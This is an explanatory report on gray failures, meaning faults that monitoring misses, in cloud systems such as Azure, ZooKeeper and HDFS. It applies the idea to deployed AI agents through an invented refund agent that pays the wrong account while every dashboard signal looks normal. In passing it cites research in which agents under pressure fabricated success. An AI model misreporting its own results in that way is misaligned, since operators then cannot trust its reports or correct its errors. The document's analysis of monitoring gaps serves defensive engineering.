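# Gray failure and differential observability in monitoring deployed AI agents

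## How software and AI agents are monitored

A gray failure is a fault that harms the people or programs that depend on a computer system while the system's own monitoring reports that it is healthy. The term comes from cloud computing, where the systems are servers, disks and networks. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, can fail in a similar way. An agent may answer promptly and raise no error but do the wrong thing. Monitoring misses this because of what it measures, and most monitoring methods are decades older than agents.

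A gray failure involves at least two parties. The *observer* is whoever or whatever is assigned to judge the system's health, such as a probe, dashboard, automated test or human reviewer. An *affected party* is anyone or anything that depends on the system or is affected by its actions, including people who never chose to use it and other programs.

### Heartbeats, probes and timeouts

The simplest failure is a crash, in which a program that has been running correctly stops early and does not resume. A crashed program cannot report its own crash, so other machines have to infer it from missing messages. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) outlines a common way to do this. Every process (a running program) sends the others an "is-alive" message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If process *p* receives no heartbeat from process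 *q* within a set time, called the timeout, *p* adds *q* to a list of processes suspected of having crashed. If a heartbeat from *q* arrives later, *p* removes *q* from the list and lengthens the timeout to make the same mistake less likely.

When messages can take arbitrarily long, an outside observer can't tell a crashed process from a very slow one. A short timeout catches crashes quickly but also puts slow machines under suspicion, while a long timeout reduces false suspicions but catches crashes later. Chandra and Toueg therefore described failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that every process that crashes is eventually suspected, and accuracy limits how often the detector suspects processes that are still running. They also noted that two processes may hold different lists of suspects at the same moment. Observers could therefore already disagree in this earlier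 work, but only about whether a process had stopped.

In a probe, the observer sends a request and waits for a reply. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, probes containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the default is one probe every 10 seconds with a one-second timeout, and three liveness probe failures in a row trigger a restart. With these settings, Kubernetes restarts a program roughly 21 to 31 seconds after it hangs, depending on when in the cycle it hung.

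When a probe sends a web request, Kubernetes checks only the three-digit status code of the response, not its text, and accepts any code from 200 to 399. A redirect to another host also passes, though Kubernetes records a warning in the event log. A container with no configured probe passes by default. Operators can replace the web request with their own command, which could in principle check almost anything. But the documentation's example of a fault for liveness probes to catch is a deadlock, where a program is running but can't make progress.

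### The fail-stop assumption

Heartbeats and simple probes work well only if a program that goes wrong also stops responding. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, defined the ideal case. A fail-stop processor halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, broke the idea into three properties. The processor stops instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see. Any other processor can detect that it has stopped. Part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable, so another machine can continue the work.

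Schneider observed that most protocols for fault-tolerant computing assumed fail-stop processors or something equivalent, but that real processors are not fail-stop and most are not even good approximations. He proposed using redundancy to approximate a fail-stop processor. To survive *k* faults, his design runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps 2*k* + 1 copies of its storage. If the processors issue different write requests to storage, all of them halt. A wrong answer therefore leads to a halt, which other machines can detect. The method depends on healthy copies of the program always making identical requests.

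### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a given text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, in which a model decides on each pass what to do next. Because the model can only write text, ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it chooses. The harness gives the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is given, and the model then writes the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the run hits a limit.

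An agent can affect things only through its tools, which let it look up a customer's purchases, send an email or complete a payment. Its memory is the text currently in the model's context window, which has a maximum length, plus any databases it can search. Its permissions are the credentials its tools run with, and they limit the damage a mistake can do. For example, an agent that can only read order records cannot misdirect money.

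Steinder and Franke of IBM note that, unlike the programs Schneider had in mind, an agent may behave differently on different runs with the same input, and neither the number of steps nor the cost is known beforehand. This makes comparing copies unreliable, because two healthy copies may take different routes to the same good result and appear faulty. Comparison can also miss a mistake that two copies of the same model share. Steinder and Franke also argue that operators cannot rely on an agent's report of its own status, citing research in which agents under pressure fabricated success. The report may also be wrong because the agent did not detect its error.

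### What an agent emits

Operators of ordinary software collect metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as the share of requests that end in an error. A log is a list of timestamped events. A trace follows a single request through the system, with a timed record, called a span, for each operation. Agents emit these too, along with counts of the tokens they read and write, which operators use to compute cost.

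OpenTelemetry, an open project, standardizes such records, including those for agents. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which the project still classed as under development, lists fields for the model's name, the conversation, the tokens read and written, the reason the model stopped writing, and the type of error if the run ended in one. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls, with fields for the tool's name and, if there was an error, the error type. Recording the values the agent passed to the tool and the result it got back is optional.

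By default, the conventions also leave out the agent's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers, because such text is often long and private, and storing it may be costly or regulated. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. A company can therefore store everything its agent wrote without any of it appearing on the screen that the on-call engineer watches.

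The transcript is the full record of those words. It contains an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results from one run, in sequence. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trace" as another name for the transcript. This report separates the two terms because a complete set of timed spans can exist without any of the content. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

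### A refund to the wrong account

In an invented run, a customer named J. Novak writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $84 back. The shop's agent calls a tool to verify the customer's identity, and the check passes. It fetches the refund policy, which covers broken goods. It then searches for the customer's account by name and gets two results, because two customers share that name. The agent picks the first, which belongs to the other customer. It calls the refund tool with that account number, and the tool returns "processed". The agent then sends the customer a polite confirmation saying to expect the money within five days.

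With the default fields and ordinary alert limits, the shop's dashboard has this to go on:

| Field | Value in this run | Why it raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Status code of the agent service | 200 | The service replied |
| Duration | 7.4 seconds | Within the usual range |
| Error type, whole run | Empty | The run did not end in an error |
| Reason the model stopped | "stop" | The answer was complete, not cut off |
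| Tokens read and written | 5,200 and 410 | Typical for a refund |
| Cost, computed from tokens | 2 cents | Close to the average |
| Tools called | Identity check, policy, account search, refund, confirmation | All permitted, in a sensible order |
| Error type, each tool call | Empty | All five calls succeeded |
| Values passed to the refund tool | Not recorded | The account number would be here |
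| Result of the account search | Not recorded | The two J. Novaks would be here |

Every entry is accurate. The service was up, the tools worked, and the payment system carried out the request as written. The customer is the first person who can notice the failure, about five days later, when no money has arrived. If the customer complains, that opens a new conversation, which may well produce another row of normal readings.

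Recording the last two fields would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not by itself trigger an alert. The wrong account number is still a valid account number, so it goes through unless something compares it with the account that paid for the kettle. Software catches a missing value more easily than a wrong value in the right format. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, includes a sample log in which a refund request lacks a required field, the payment interface rejects it with status code 400, and an error appears about a third of a second after the first warning.

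Monitoring cost would not have caught the refund agent's mistake either. In August 2026, on the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, engineers who run agents in production advised raising an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average. This is a good way to find an agent stuck calling the same tool in a loop, but the refund agent made a single quick mistake at the normal price. The engineers also list whether the agent did what it said it did as one of the questions that standard monitoring leaves open.

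Operational health signals, such as uptime, latency, error rate and cost, measure whether the system runs. Behavioral health signals measure whether what the agent said or did was correct, permitted and wanted.

Having behavioral signals is no guarantee that they cover the right thing. Anthropic's guide includes a made-up test for a refund agent, with checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and based its reply on the policy, and that the database shows the refund as processed. The J. Novak run could pass every one of them, because none concerns whose account received the money. (The guide offers the test as an illustration of what checks look like, so this is hardly a criticism of it.)

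Wang and colleagues give two more constructed cases in which every tool call succeeds. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep an existing appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. In the other, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. The second mistake is harder to catch. An observer can detect the early cancellation from tool names and times alone, if somebody has written the rule down, but has to read the receipt for the tour and judge what the expense was for.

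Monitoring the content of an agent's messages and tool calls can catch bad decisions, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues built 32 small tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a single bad decision, such as selecting the wrong order or skipping the policy check. With no intervention, a quarter of the runs passed, the same share that had no planted error. When the agent could repair its work after a failed final check, the end state was correct in 99% of runs, but only 50% had avoided an unsafe operation along the way, since a later correction does not erase a change to the wrong order. They then added a detector that followed the agent's messages, tool calls and results during the run and could interrupt it. This raised the safe share to 87.5%, and the detector caught all 72 faulty runs without a false alarm on the other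 24. Because the experimenters planted the errors themselves, this perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch errors nobody anticipated. The detector used much the same material that OpenTelemetry omits by default, and it helped most when it intervened before the harmful action.

Cloud engineers have spent years studying failures that their monitors miss, which they call gray failures. In the cases they studied, something was broken, even if only slightly. Nothing is broken in that sense in the refund run, and a restart would change nothing. It is unclear whether a framework made for faulty servers helps with agents that run well but act wrongly.

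## Gray failures in Microsoft Azure and the definition of differential observability

Microsoft Azure rents out computing power, storage and networking from its data centers. Like other cloud providers, it keeps spare machines, disks and switches to replace broken ones, but a spare helps only if something detects the failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) reported in *Gray Failure*, a paper from the HotOS workshop on operating systems, that failures their detectors missed caused most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure. They based this on their own experience rather than a count.

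Huang and colleagues' talk listed several competing definitions of a gray failure. One was a performance problem, another was a bug that comes and goes, and a third was a slow decline such as a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. Under a fourth definition, a failure is gray if people disagree about whether it is a failure, as when some people think losing 2% of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) is a failure and others don't. Huang and colleagues wanted a more formal definition that would also suggest what to do.

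### The model and the four combinations

In this model, the *system* is whatever provides a service, such as a storage service or a data-center network. The *applications* are whatever uses it, such as a website, another system or a person. The system contains an *observer* and a *reactor*, which acts on the observer's findings, for example by restarting a component or routing traffic around it. One program can fill both roles. Applications detect problems for themselves when they use the system and get slow replies or errors.

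A system experiences gray failure when at least one application finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. That is the definition as Adrian Colyer's review, *Gray failure*, quotes it. *Differential observability* is the broader condition in which two parties reach different conclusions about whether the same system is working. With two possible verdicts on each side, there are four combinations:

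| | Every application finds the system healthy | At least one application finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | Healthy, or a minor latent fault | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash or other fail-stop failure |

Differential observability can therefore be harmless. Suppose a disk dies, the observer registers it, and the reactor switches to another copy of the data before any customer notices. The verdicts differ only because fault tolerance kept the failure from affecting customers. A false alarm produces the same pair of verdicts, so the table alone can't distinguish the two cases. In a crash the verdicts agree and the reactor can start repairs, but in a gray failure it does nothing because the observer has reported no fault.

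Under this definition, a gray failure is a problem that an application detects and the monitoring system misses, whatever the cause. The same slow disk could be a gray failure in one data center and an ordinary failure in another with better monitoring. A corrupted file is only a latent fault until an application tries to read it. Taken literally, the definition also includes cases where the application reporting the problem is itself broken, which is a weakness when engineers have to decide which report to trust.

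### Good heartbeats from an unreachable machine

Azure's customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. A small program inside each one, the guest agent, sends heartbeats to a host agent on the same server. The host agent reports to the fabric controller, the software that manages the cluster. When a virtual machine crashes, its heartbeats stop, the host agent reports it dead to the controller, and the machine is rebooted.

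In the incident that Huang and colleagues described, a virtual machine had a network problem, but its guest agent was still running. The agent's heartbeats never left the physical server, so they didn't cross the broken connection. The controller kept receiving reports that the machine was healthy and took no action, while the customer could not log in. Colyer recounts that recovery in such incidents started only after a user reported the problem.

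An even simpler example involves only one program. The Paper Trail's review *Gray Failures* describes the paper's example of a service with two threads (parts of a program that run side by side), one that serves requests and one that sends heartbeats. If the first thread gets stuck, the second keeps sending heartbeats, so the failure detector still reports the service as available even though nobody can use it.

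*Gray Failure*, a later talk (Huang and Li, 2024), describes a real case from ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use to coordinate their work. A brief network problem left the leader of a ZooKeeper cluster stuck in the middle of sending data while it held a lock that other operations needed. Clients could no longer write, but the leader's heartbeats continued, so the other members did not elect a replacement. The leader also still answered "imok" to the standard health check.

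### More switches, lower availability

In a data center, packets between distant racks of servers pass through one of several core switches. If a core switch crashes, its neighbors detect the failure and route traffic through the others, so adding core switches improves availability. But if a switch silently drops some packets, it still appears healthy to its neighbors, which keep sending it traffic. Applications then experience errors, or delays while the lost packets are resent.

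For an application that sends one request to one server, extra switches make no difference, because the request crosses only one core switch anyway. A search engine works differently. It sends each query to many servers and waits for nearly all of them to answer. Suppose there are *n* core switches, and a query goes to *m* servers, with each message taking a random switch. One message misses a particular switch with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. The chance that at least one of the *m* messages crosses it is therefore

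1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

This approaches certainty as *m* grows. Take an invented network in which each core switch has a 1% chance of being faulty at any moment, independently of the rest, and a query goes to 100 servers:

| Core switches | Chance that at least one is faulty | Chance that a query crosses a particular switch | Chance that a query meets a faulty switch | Same chance for a request to one server |
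|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | Almost 100% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 99.8% | 14.8% | 1% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 79.3% | 39.9% | 1% |

With four switches, a query crosses practically all of them, so if one is faulty, the query will almost certainly cross it. With 64 switches, a query misses about a fifth of them, but its chance of crossing a faulty one is ten times higher because there are so many more switches that can fail.

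A query can pass through a faulty switch unharmed, though. If a faulty switch delays everything that passes through it, the fourth column is also the chance of a delayed query. But if it drops only one packet in 50, and each server's share of the query is a single packet, the chance of losing any packet rises from 1.6% with four switches to 2.0% with 64. More switches mean more faults, but fewer of the query's messages go through each switch. So how much redundancy hurts depends heavily on how severe the fault is.

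Two reviewers doubted that this case is about gray failure. Murat Demirbas objects in *Paper review. Gray Failure* that the setup is the opposite of redundancy, because the query succeeds only if every component works, whereas redundancy lets it succeed if some do. The reviewer at The Paper Trail wrote that extra hardware brings extra faults even when a detector catches them all, but conceded that undetected faults may do more harm because they last longer. Both points seem right as calculations of the odds, but the engineers' mistake was understandable. Huang replied to Demirbas that the case came from real events at Azure. The network team's added switches worked well at first, and the odd symptom appeared only after another team, such as the one behind the Bing search engine, moved its traffic onto the network.

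Networks for training AI models now have the same weakness by design. The processors in a training run repeatedly stop to exchange results, and all of them wait for the slowest transfer. Switches spread each transfer's packets over all available paths to use the network fully, so one bad link affects many transfers. In *SpraySense*, Krebs, Amir and colleagues (2026) simulated such an exchange with eight paths. When a single link lost 3% of its packets, each affected transfer lost only 0.375% of its packets, but the 99th-percentile completion time (the time within which 99% of exchanges finish) rose by 14.7%.

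### From latent to gray to total failure

Azure's storage service keeps copies of data on many servers. A storage manager tracks which servers are healthy, and front-end machines send customers' writes to those. In the incident that Huang and colleagues described, one server had almost run out of space, and a bug kept the manager from detecting this. The failure then developed in stages:

1. The manager listed the full server as healthy, so writes kept arriving. Some customers' virtual machines got storage errors, which made this a gray failure.
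2. The server crashed during a write. The manager registered the crash, and for a while its verdict matched the customers'.
3. The server rebooted, as full as before. The manager listed it as healthy again, and the gray failure resumed.
4. After more crashes, the manager classed the server as broken and removed it.
5. The service had to copy the lost server's data onto the remaining ones. This used up their space, and more of them went the same way.

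Eventually, failures cascaded across the service. By then the observer detected the same failures as the applications, but too late to help.

Huang and colleagues observed a common pattern. In the latent stage, a system has minor faults that it suppresses. As the faults grow, they begin to affect applications, but the observer still doesn't detect them. Finally the system goes down and the observer detects the failure. A memory leak typically follows this course, and an intermittent fault can repeat the cycle many times, as happened with the full server.

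The reviewer at The Paper Trail argued that the cascade would have happened even with perfect detection, because removing any server puts more load on the rest. Removing a server does have that effect, but an earlier warning would have allowed a gentler response. Colyer suggested back-pressure, in which an overloaded server makes its senders slow down. For the latent stage, Demirbas concluded that software may hide a fault from its users but should at least log it where somebody can find it.

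### Whose fault is a crashed virtual machine?

An Azure virtual machine runs in a computing cluster and reaches its disks in a separate storage cluster over the network. If a disk does not respond for two minutes, the software that runs the virtual machine crashes it to protect the data. The computing cluster's failure detector then records a crash in that cluster, even though the cause may be in storage or the network. Huang and colleagues had seen teams blame each other in such cases because none had clear evidence of the cause.

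*Deepview*, a later Azure paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that shares four authors with the 2017 one, reports that lost access to disks caused 52% of virtual machines' unplanned downtime over a year. Some of the underlying failures were plain outages rather than gray failures. One large network incident set off 363 related incidents in different services.

The Deepview paper also describes a storage cluster that went into service with a test feature switched on by mistake. The feature marked some disks as deleted, which crashed the virtual machines that used them. Only about ten machines an hour were affected at first, and never more than 28. The cluster looked almost entirely healthy to the storage team, even though each affected customer had lost a whole machine. Deepview traced the problem to the new cluster by comparing failures across many pairs of computing and storage clusters. Azure's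 previous alarm threshold would have caught it 22 hours later.

### The remedies the authors proposed

Huang and colleagues thought the obvious remedy, having the system measure exactly what its applications experience, was infeasible because a cloud provider serves many customers with different workloads and cannot track how each of them uses the system. Their abstract instead recommends narrowing the gap between different components' perceptions of failure, and the talk outlined four ways to do it.

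The first is to monitor several health signals instead of only checking whether a component is up. The talk compared this to doctors, who can't rely on a heartbeat alone. The second is to send probes that imitate common uses of the system. The third is to combine observations from many components. A failed probe may reveal that something is wrong on a path but not which part, and comparing many paths narrows this down. The fourth is to follow health signals over time to catch a fault while it is still latent or has just become a gray failure. Colyer cautions that many faults are harmless, so intervening early can do more damage than the fault itself.

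Designers must also decide where to combine the observations. An observer near the core of the system may miss what the applications experience, while one near the applications may detect a fault late because retries and other built-in protections hide it. Huang and colleagues favored a separate layer outside the system's core but connected to the observer or the reactor. They did not work out this design in the 2017 paper, but in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018) built a detector that relies on the errors components encounter when they use each other.

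By 2024 Azure had put versions of all four ideas into practice, according to Huang and Li. For example, customers can report problems through a programming interface. Where privacy rules or cost prevent Azure from looking inside a customer's machine, it estimates the customer's problems from measurements on the physical server. Tracking memory use over time to find leaks cut reboots caused by low memory by a factor of 41.

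The reviewer at The Paper Trail was less impressed by the call for more signals. The reviewer argued that operators already collect many measurements from every machine but lack a good way to decide which combinations of 50 readings amount to a failure. The reviewer also thought repair was harder than detection, because complicated automatic responses to subtle faults are themselves risky.

### Hardware that slows down without stopping

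The Azure cases come from one company, but there is broader evidence, at least for hardware. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports of hardware that kept working but ran much slower than it should. The reports came from five companies, four universities and three national laboratories, with clusters ranging from 100 machines to more than 10,000. Engineers and operators wrote them in plain text, and the incidents date from 2000 to 2017.

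Each institution reported a root cause only once, however many times it had seen it, so the numbers measure the variety of causes rather than how often hardware slows down. The researchers had wanted to do a statistical study, but many institutions kept no database of hardware performance or had no clearance to take part. The engineers remembered these incidents because they had been severe, so milder ones are probably missing.

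The reports cover every major type of hardware. Of 112 root causes, 29 involved networks, 25 processors, 23 hard disks, 22 solid-state drives and 13 memory. The most common cause was a device error or wear, but 39% came from outside the slow component, from temperature, power, surroundings or configuration. In one case, disks that read 100 megabytes a second in the office read only 100 kilobytes a second in the data center, where faulty fans were shaking them. In another, an operator rocked in an office chair next to a storage cluster, and the chair kept knocking drives out of their slots.

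Many slowdowns began as a different kind of fault. Hardware hides small errors by retrying a read, correcting a flipped bit or resending a packet. This takes little time while errors are rare, but as they become frequent, the device spends so much time correcting them that it is always slow. A component that fails completely can also slow others down. In one data center, every four machines shared two power supplies, and when one supply failed, the other could run the machines only at half speed. The operators could not monitor the power supplies and took days to find the cause.

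About half of the cases with a reported detection time took weeks or months to detect. In an expanded version of the study by Gunawi and colleagues, with 114 reports from 14 institutions, the share was about two thirds. The researchers defined detection as pinpointing the faulty hardware, and in many cases people must have known much earlier that something was slow. Not every slow device should therefore be counted as a gray failure.

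The expanded version also explains how a monitor that works by comparison can miss a slow part. Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, divides a job into tasks and starts a backup copy of any task that falls behind the others. Suppose one machine has a slow network card and every task in a job needs data from that machine. All of the tasks are then equally slow, so Hadoop starts no backups. The slow tasks also occupy places on healthy machines that other jobs need. In an experiment, this slowed a cluster of 30 machines from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours.

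One response is to shut down slow hardware, since other machines can handle a stopped machine. An institution in the study used software that shut a machine down when its temperature or voltage came close to the limit, reasoning that "a dead node is better than a slow node". This is Schneider's fail-stop idea again, and its drawback is that a false alarm takes out a healthy machine. Removing a machine that really is slow can also cause harm, as it did with Azure's full storage server. In another deployment, some machines ran 10 to 20% slow, but removing them would have risked losing data.

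### Poor detectors and undefined health

Demirbas's more basic objection to the 2017 paper was that if engineers had written down what healthy behavior is, they would have noticed that their detectors didn't check for it. On this view, a gray failure is just a gap in the specification, and describing it in terms of differing observations adds little.

Huang replied that nobody can write a complete specification for a real cloud system in advance, and that checking one might take too many resources. Some behavior, such as a component not responding for 10 milliseconds, also can't be judged without context. He relayed a distinction Jeff Mogul had raised at the workshop between *extrinsic* and *intrinsic* gray failures. Extrinsic ones come from poorly built detectors, and engineers can gradually fix those. Intrinsic ones come from the difficulty of defining and measuring the level of service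 a system should deliver.

The paper used the same two words but gave a different reason for intrinsic failures. In the passage Colyer quotes, they are intrinsic because each component has only a partial view of the system. The difference matters in practice because pooling observations can make up for partial views but can't determine how much packet loss is too much.

Azure's cases fall on both sides of Mogul's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic cases. The full storage server was extrinsic, since fixing the bug that hid the shortage would have revealed it. The unreachable virtual machine looks extrinsic too, because a connection test from outside would have failed. The switch is harder to place. Engineers can measure its packet loss, but a loss that delays a search engine's queries may never affect a simple website, so no single limit suits both. An Amazon outage that Huang and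 colleagues cite is a clearer intrinsic case. A memory leak brought down part of the service, and the monitor tracking memory use raised no alarm because Amazon had found it difficult to set accurate alarm limits for a system whose normal memory use kept changing.

A better specification would help with extrinsic failures, so Demirbas's objection holds for those. For intrinsic failures, Huang's answer was to look for errors in the programs that depend on a component. The component's health may be hard to judge in isolation, but an unhealthy component usually causes such errors, and engineers can collect them without first agreeing on a complete definition of health.

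## Detecting gray failures through the components that suffer them

Panorama, the 2018 detector, collects the errors that components run into when they use one another. In the talk *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, Huang presented it as a solution based on differential observability. Huang later helped build two tools, OmegaGen and Oathkeeper, for failures that callers may never run into. OmegaGen generates code that imitates a program's own operations. Oathkeeper infers rules from past failures and checks whether the system still follows them.

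### How Panorama turns callers into reporters

A caller often has evidence of a failure but discards it. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server asks the cluster's leader for a snapshot of the data. If the reply lacks the expected signature, the server writes a warning in its own log and closes the connection. This handles the error locally, but the server doesn't report the leader's bad reply to any other component. Huang and colleagues suspected that modular design encourages this, because programmers learn to keep each component's problems inside that component.

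Panorama's analysis tool adds the missing reports before the program goes into production. It works through the source code in three steps:

1. It finds the calls from one process or thread to another, such as a request sent over the network.
2. For each call, it works out which component is the observer and which is the *subject*, the component under observation.
3. It looks nearby for code that handles an error from the call or rejects the reply, for instance because a field is missing. There it inserts a line that reports the subject as unhealthy. After successful calls, it inserts a line that reports the subject as healthy.

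The tool leaves out doubtful evidence. For example, if a program raises an error because the sum of two numbers is too large, and only one of them came from the other component, the tool inserts no report because the local number may be the wrong one. Developers still have to mark which functions cross from one component to another, which took between 16 and 65 annotations per system. Annotating HDFS, Hadoop's file system, took one researcher about a day and a half.

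### Late evidence and conflicting reports

The first version of Panorama missed a failure in ZooKeeper because of a queue. A corrupted packet had stopped the thread in the ZooKeeper leader that prepares incoming requests. Another thread kept adding requests to the stopped thread's queue, and Panorama counted each addition as evidence that the stopped thread was healthy. Adding a request would have caused an error only if the queue were full, and it had room for about two billion requests.

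Huang and colleagues found that this kind of indirection was common in the systems they examined, so they split the evidence into two reports. When a request goes into a queue, the inserted code reports the subject's status as PENDING. When the result arrives, a second report records whether the subject is healthy. If too many PENDING reports accumulate without a second report, Panorama counts them as unhealthy. The same method detects a call that never returns, where the caller is stuck and can't report anything afterwards.

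Callers may also disagree about a component. If Panorama trusted only the latest report, a server with intermittent errors would seem healthy whenever a request happened to succeed. If it accepted any negative report, one broken observer could put healthy components under suspicion. It therefore takes a vote in two stages:

- **Within each observer's reports:** Panorama groups recent reports by context, meaning what the observer was doing at the time, such as reading a snapshot. It finds the subject unhealthy in that context if the latest report is negative or if healthy reports lack a strict majority. It looks back only a few steps past a change of status, and old reports expire.
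- **Across observers:** For each context, a simple majority of the observers decides.

An overloaded ZooKeeper server repeatedly reported its healthy leader as unhealthy, but Panorama still classified the leader as healthy because most observers reported it that way. When many servers were overloaded at once, the majority was wrong and Panorama misidentified the leader as the problem.

### Fifteen failures in under seven seconds

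Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 production gray failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and the databases Cassandra and HBase. Panorama detected all of them, in 0.2 to 7 seconds each and mostly in under 3. They also gave three kinds of existing detector five minutes per failure: the systems' built-in detectors, a research system called Falcon, and a detector that raises a suspicion score when heartbeats are late. Together, these caught one failure, after 86 seconds, when a partial fault in Cassandra had become complete.

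False alarms were rare. In 25 hours of normal operation, Panorama produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were negative, all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. Panorama slowed the monitored systems by less than 3%. The 15 failures were severe, though, and in some of them every write failed, which gave callers plenty of errors to report.

Panorama relies on some caller being able to recognize a bad reply. In the refund run, only the customer can recognize one, and Panorama's reporting code would record a success at every step.

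The shop could use the PENDING status to catch the mistake. It would mark the kettle order as awaiting a refund, and clear the mark only when money reaches the account that paid for the order. In J. Novak's case the mark would stay, and the shop would raise an alarm after a deadline. But if the shop attached the mark to the refund transaction instead of the order, the payment to the wrong account would clear it.

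Panorama's majority vote would suit the shop less well. A faulty ZooKeeper leader causes errors for many callers, but a misdirected refund harms one customer among thousands who got their money. Under a majority rule, the shop would dismiss that customer's complaint as the report of one biased observer, unless it judged each order separately. Panorama also assumes that components trust each other, but some customers lie about refunds, so the shop would have to check a complaint against its payment records before counting it.

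### OmegaGen's imitation watchdogs

Some failures affect work that no caller sees directly, such as the background task that tidies up a database's files. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) studied 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five open-source systems. In a partial failure, a fault breaks or badly slows one function of a process without crashing it. In 48 cases some function got stuck, and in 17 it became very slow. Another 15 were silent, with effects such as lost data or wrong results. Of the 100 failures, 71 needed a particular input, environment or fault in another process to trigger them, which makes such failures hard to find in tests before release. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours.

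The tool OmegaGen generates a *watchdog*, a piece of code that runs inside the monitored process alongside the main program and repeats small parts of that program's work. If the repeated work hangs or fails, the original operation is probably hanging or failing too.

Most of the design lies in deciding what to imitate. ZooKeeper, for example, regularly saves a snapshot of its data. The function that does this goes through the stored items one by one. For each item it takes a lock, increases a counter, writes the item out and looks up which items come below it. In the ZooKeeper outage from Huang and Li's talk, the leader got stuck on this write. OmegaGen reduces such a program as follows:

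1. It finds the code that runs continuously, meaning open-ended loops and the functions they call. One-off tasks, such as creating a database, drop out.
2. Within that code, it marks operations that depend heavily on their surroundings, such as using a file or the network, waiting for a lock or allocating memory. Arithmetic and sorting drop out, because developers can test them before release.
3. It removes everything unmarked, working down from the top function, and drops any function that ends up empty. In the snapshot function, only the write remains.
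4. It adds lines to the main program that save the data each remaining operation is using. The watchdog then imitates the operation with real data, and only after the main program has reached it.
5. It adds checks for errors, for operations that take more than four seconds, and for operations that become much slower than their recent average.

The watchdog must imitate the main program's operations without disturbing the program. It writes to a test file in the same directory the program uses, so a failing disk affects both. By default, it replaces network messages with a ping, and it reuses data the program has already read instead of reading it again. When Lou and colleagues switched these protections off, snapshots became corrupted and systems crashed.

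They tested the watchdogs on 22 real failures in six systems, seven of them from the study that had guided the design. The watchdogs caught 20, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and narrowed down the location of 18. In one Cassandra failure, the watchdog ran into a bad disk almost four seconds before the main program did. The researchers wrote four other detectors for comparison:

| Detector | What it checks | Failures caught, out of 22 | Highest false-alarm rate in any system |
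|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen watchdogs | Imitated operations | 20 | 1.2%, or 0.07% with a second check |
| Signal checker | Logs and performance metrics | 11 | 9.6% |
| Resource checker | Memory, disk and active threads | 9 | 6.3% |
| Client checker, modeled on Panorama | Replies that clients receive | 7 | Not given |
| Probe checker | Internal functions, called with artificial requests | 3 | 0% |

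The client checker caught seven failures, which may understate what Panorama can detect, because Panorama also places reporters between threads inside a process. The result does show how much a detector misses if it relies on clients alone. The client checker also attributed one failure to a process that was not at fault.

The signal checker caught both failures that the watchdogs missed, so together the two methods caught all 22 failures. In one of the two that the watchdogs missed, a Hadoop component could not look up a new machine's network address. OmegaGen had left the failing function out of the watchdog's checks as harmless because it mainly built a data structure.

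The watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of moderate, fault-free work. False alarm rates were highest in runs with heavy load, restarts or temporary errors. Rerunning a failed check, or testing the affected feature, removed most of these alarms. Even so, at a false alarm rate of 0.07%, a check that runs every second would raise about 60 false alarms a day. The watchdogs also reduced the number of requests the systems could handle by 5.0 to 6.6%, more than Panorama's reports did. But they exposed a new bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper, similar to the snapshot bug, which developers had overlooked when they fixed the earlier one.

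OmegaGen is based on the assumption that imitating an operation will reproduce its failure. For the refund agent, its reduction would keep the calls to the model and the tools because they use the network, but it would probably drop the choice between the two accounts as ordinary logic. The imitation would then correctly show that the payment system was reachable, but it would not test the choice of account.

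To catch the mistake, a watchdog would have to repeat the choice by giving the model the same search results with the refund tool disabled. Real customer data would help, since an artificial test customer would probably have a unique name. But a model that picked the first J. Novak once may well do so again, and then the check would wrongly confirm the choice. If the second run picked the other account, the disagreement would show that at least one choice was wrong, but not which.

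### Systems that run but break their promises

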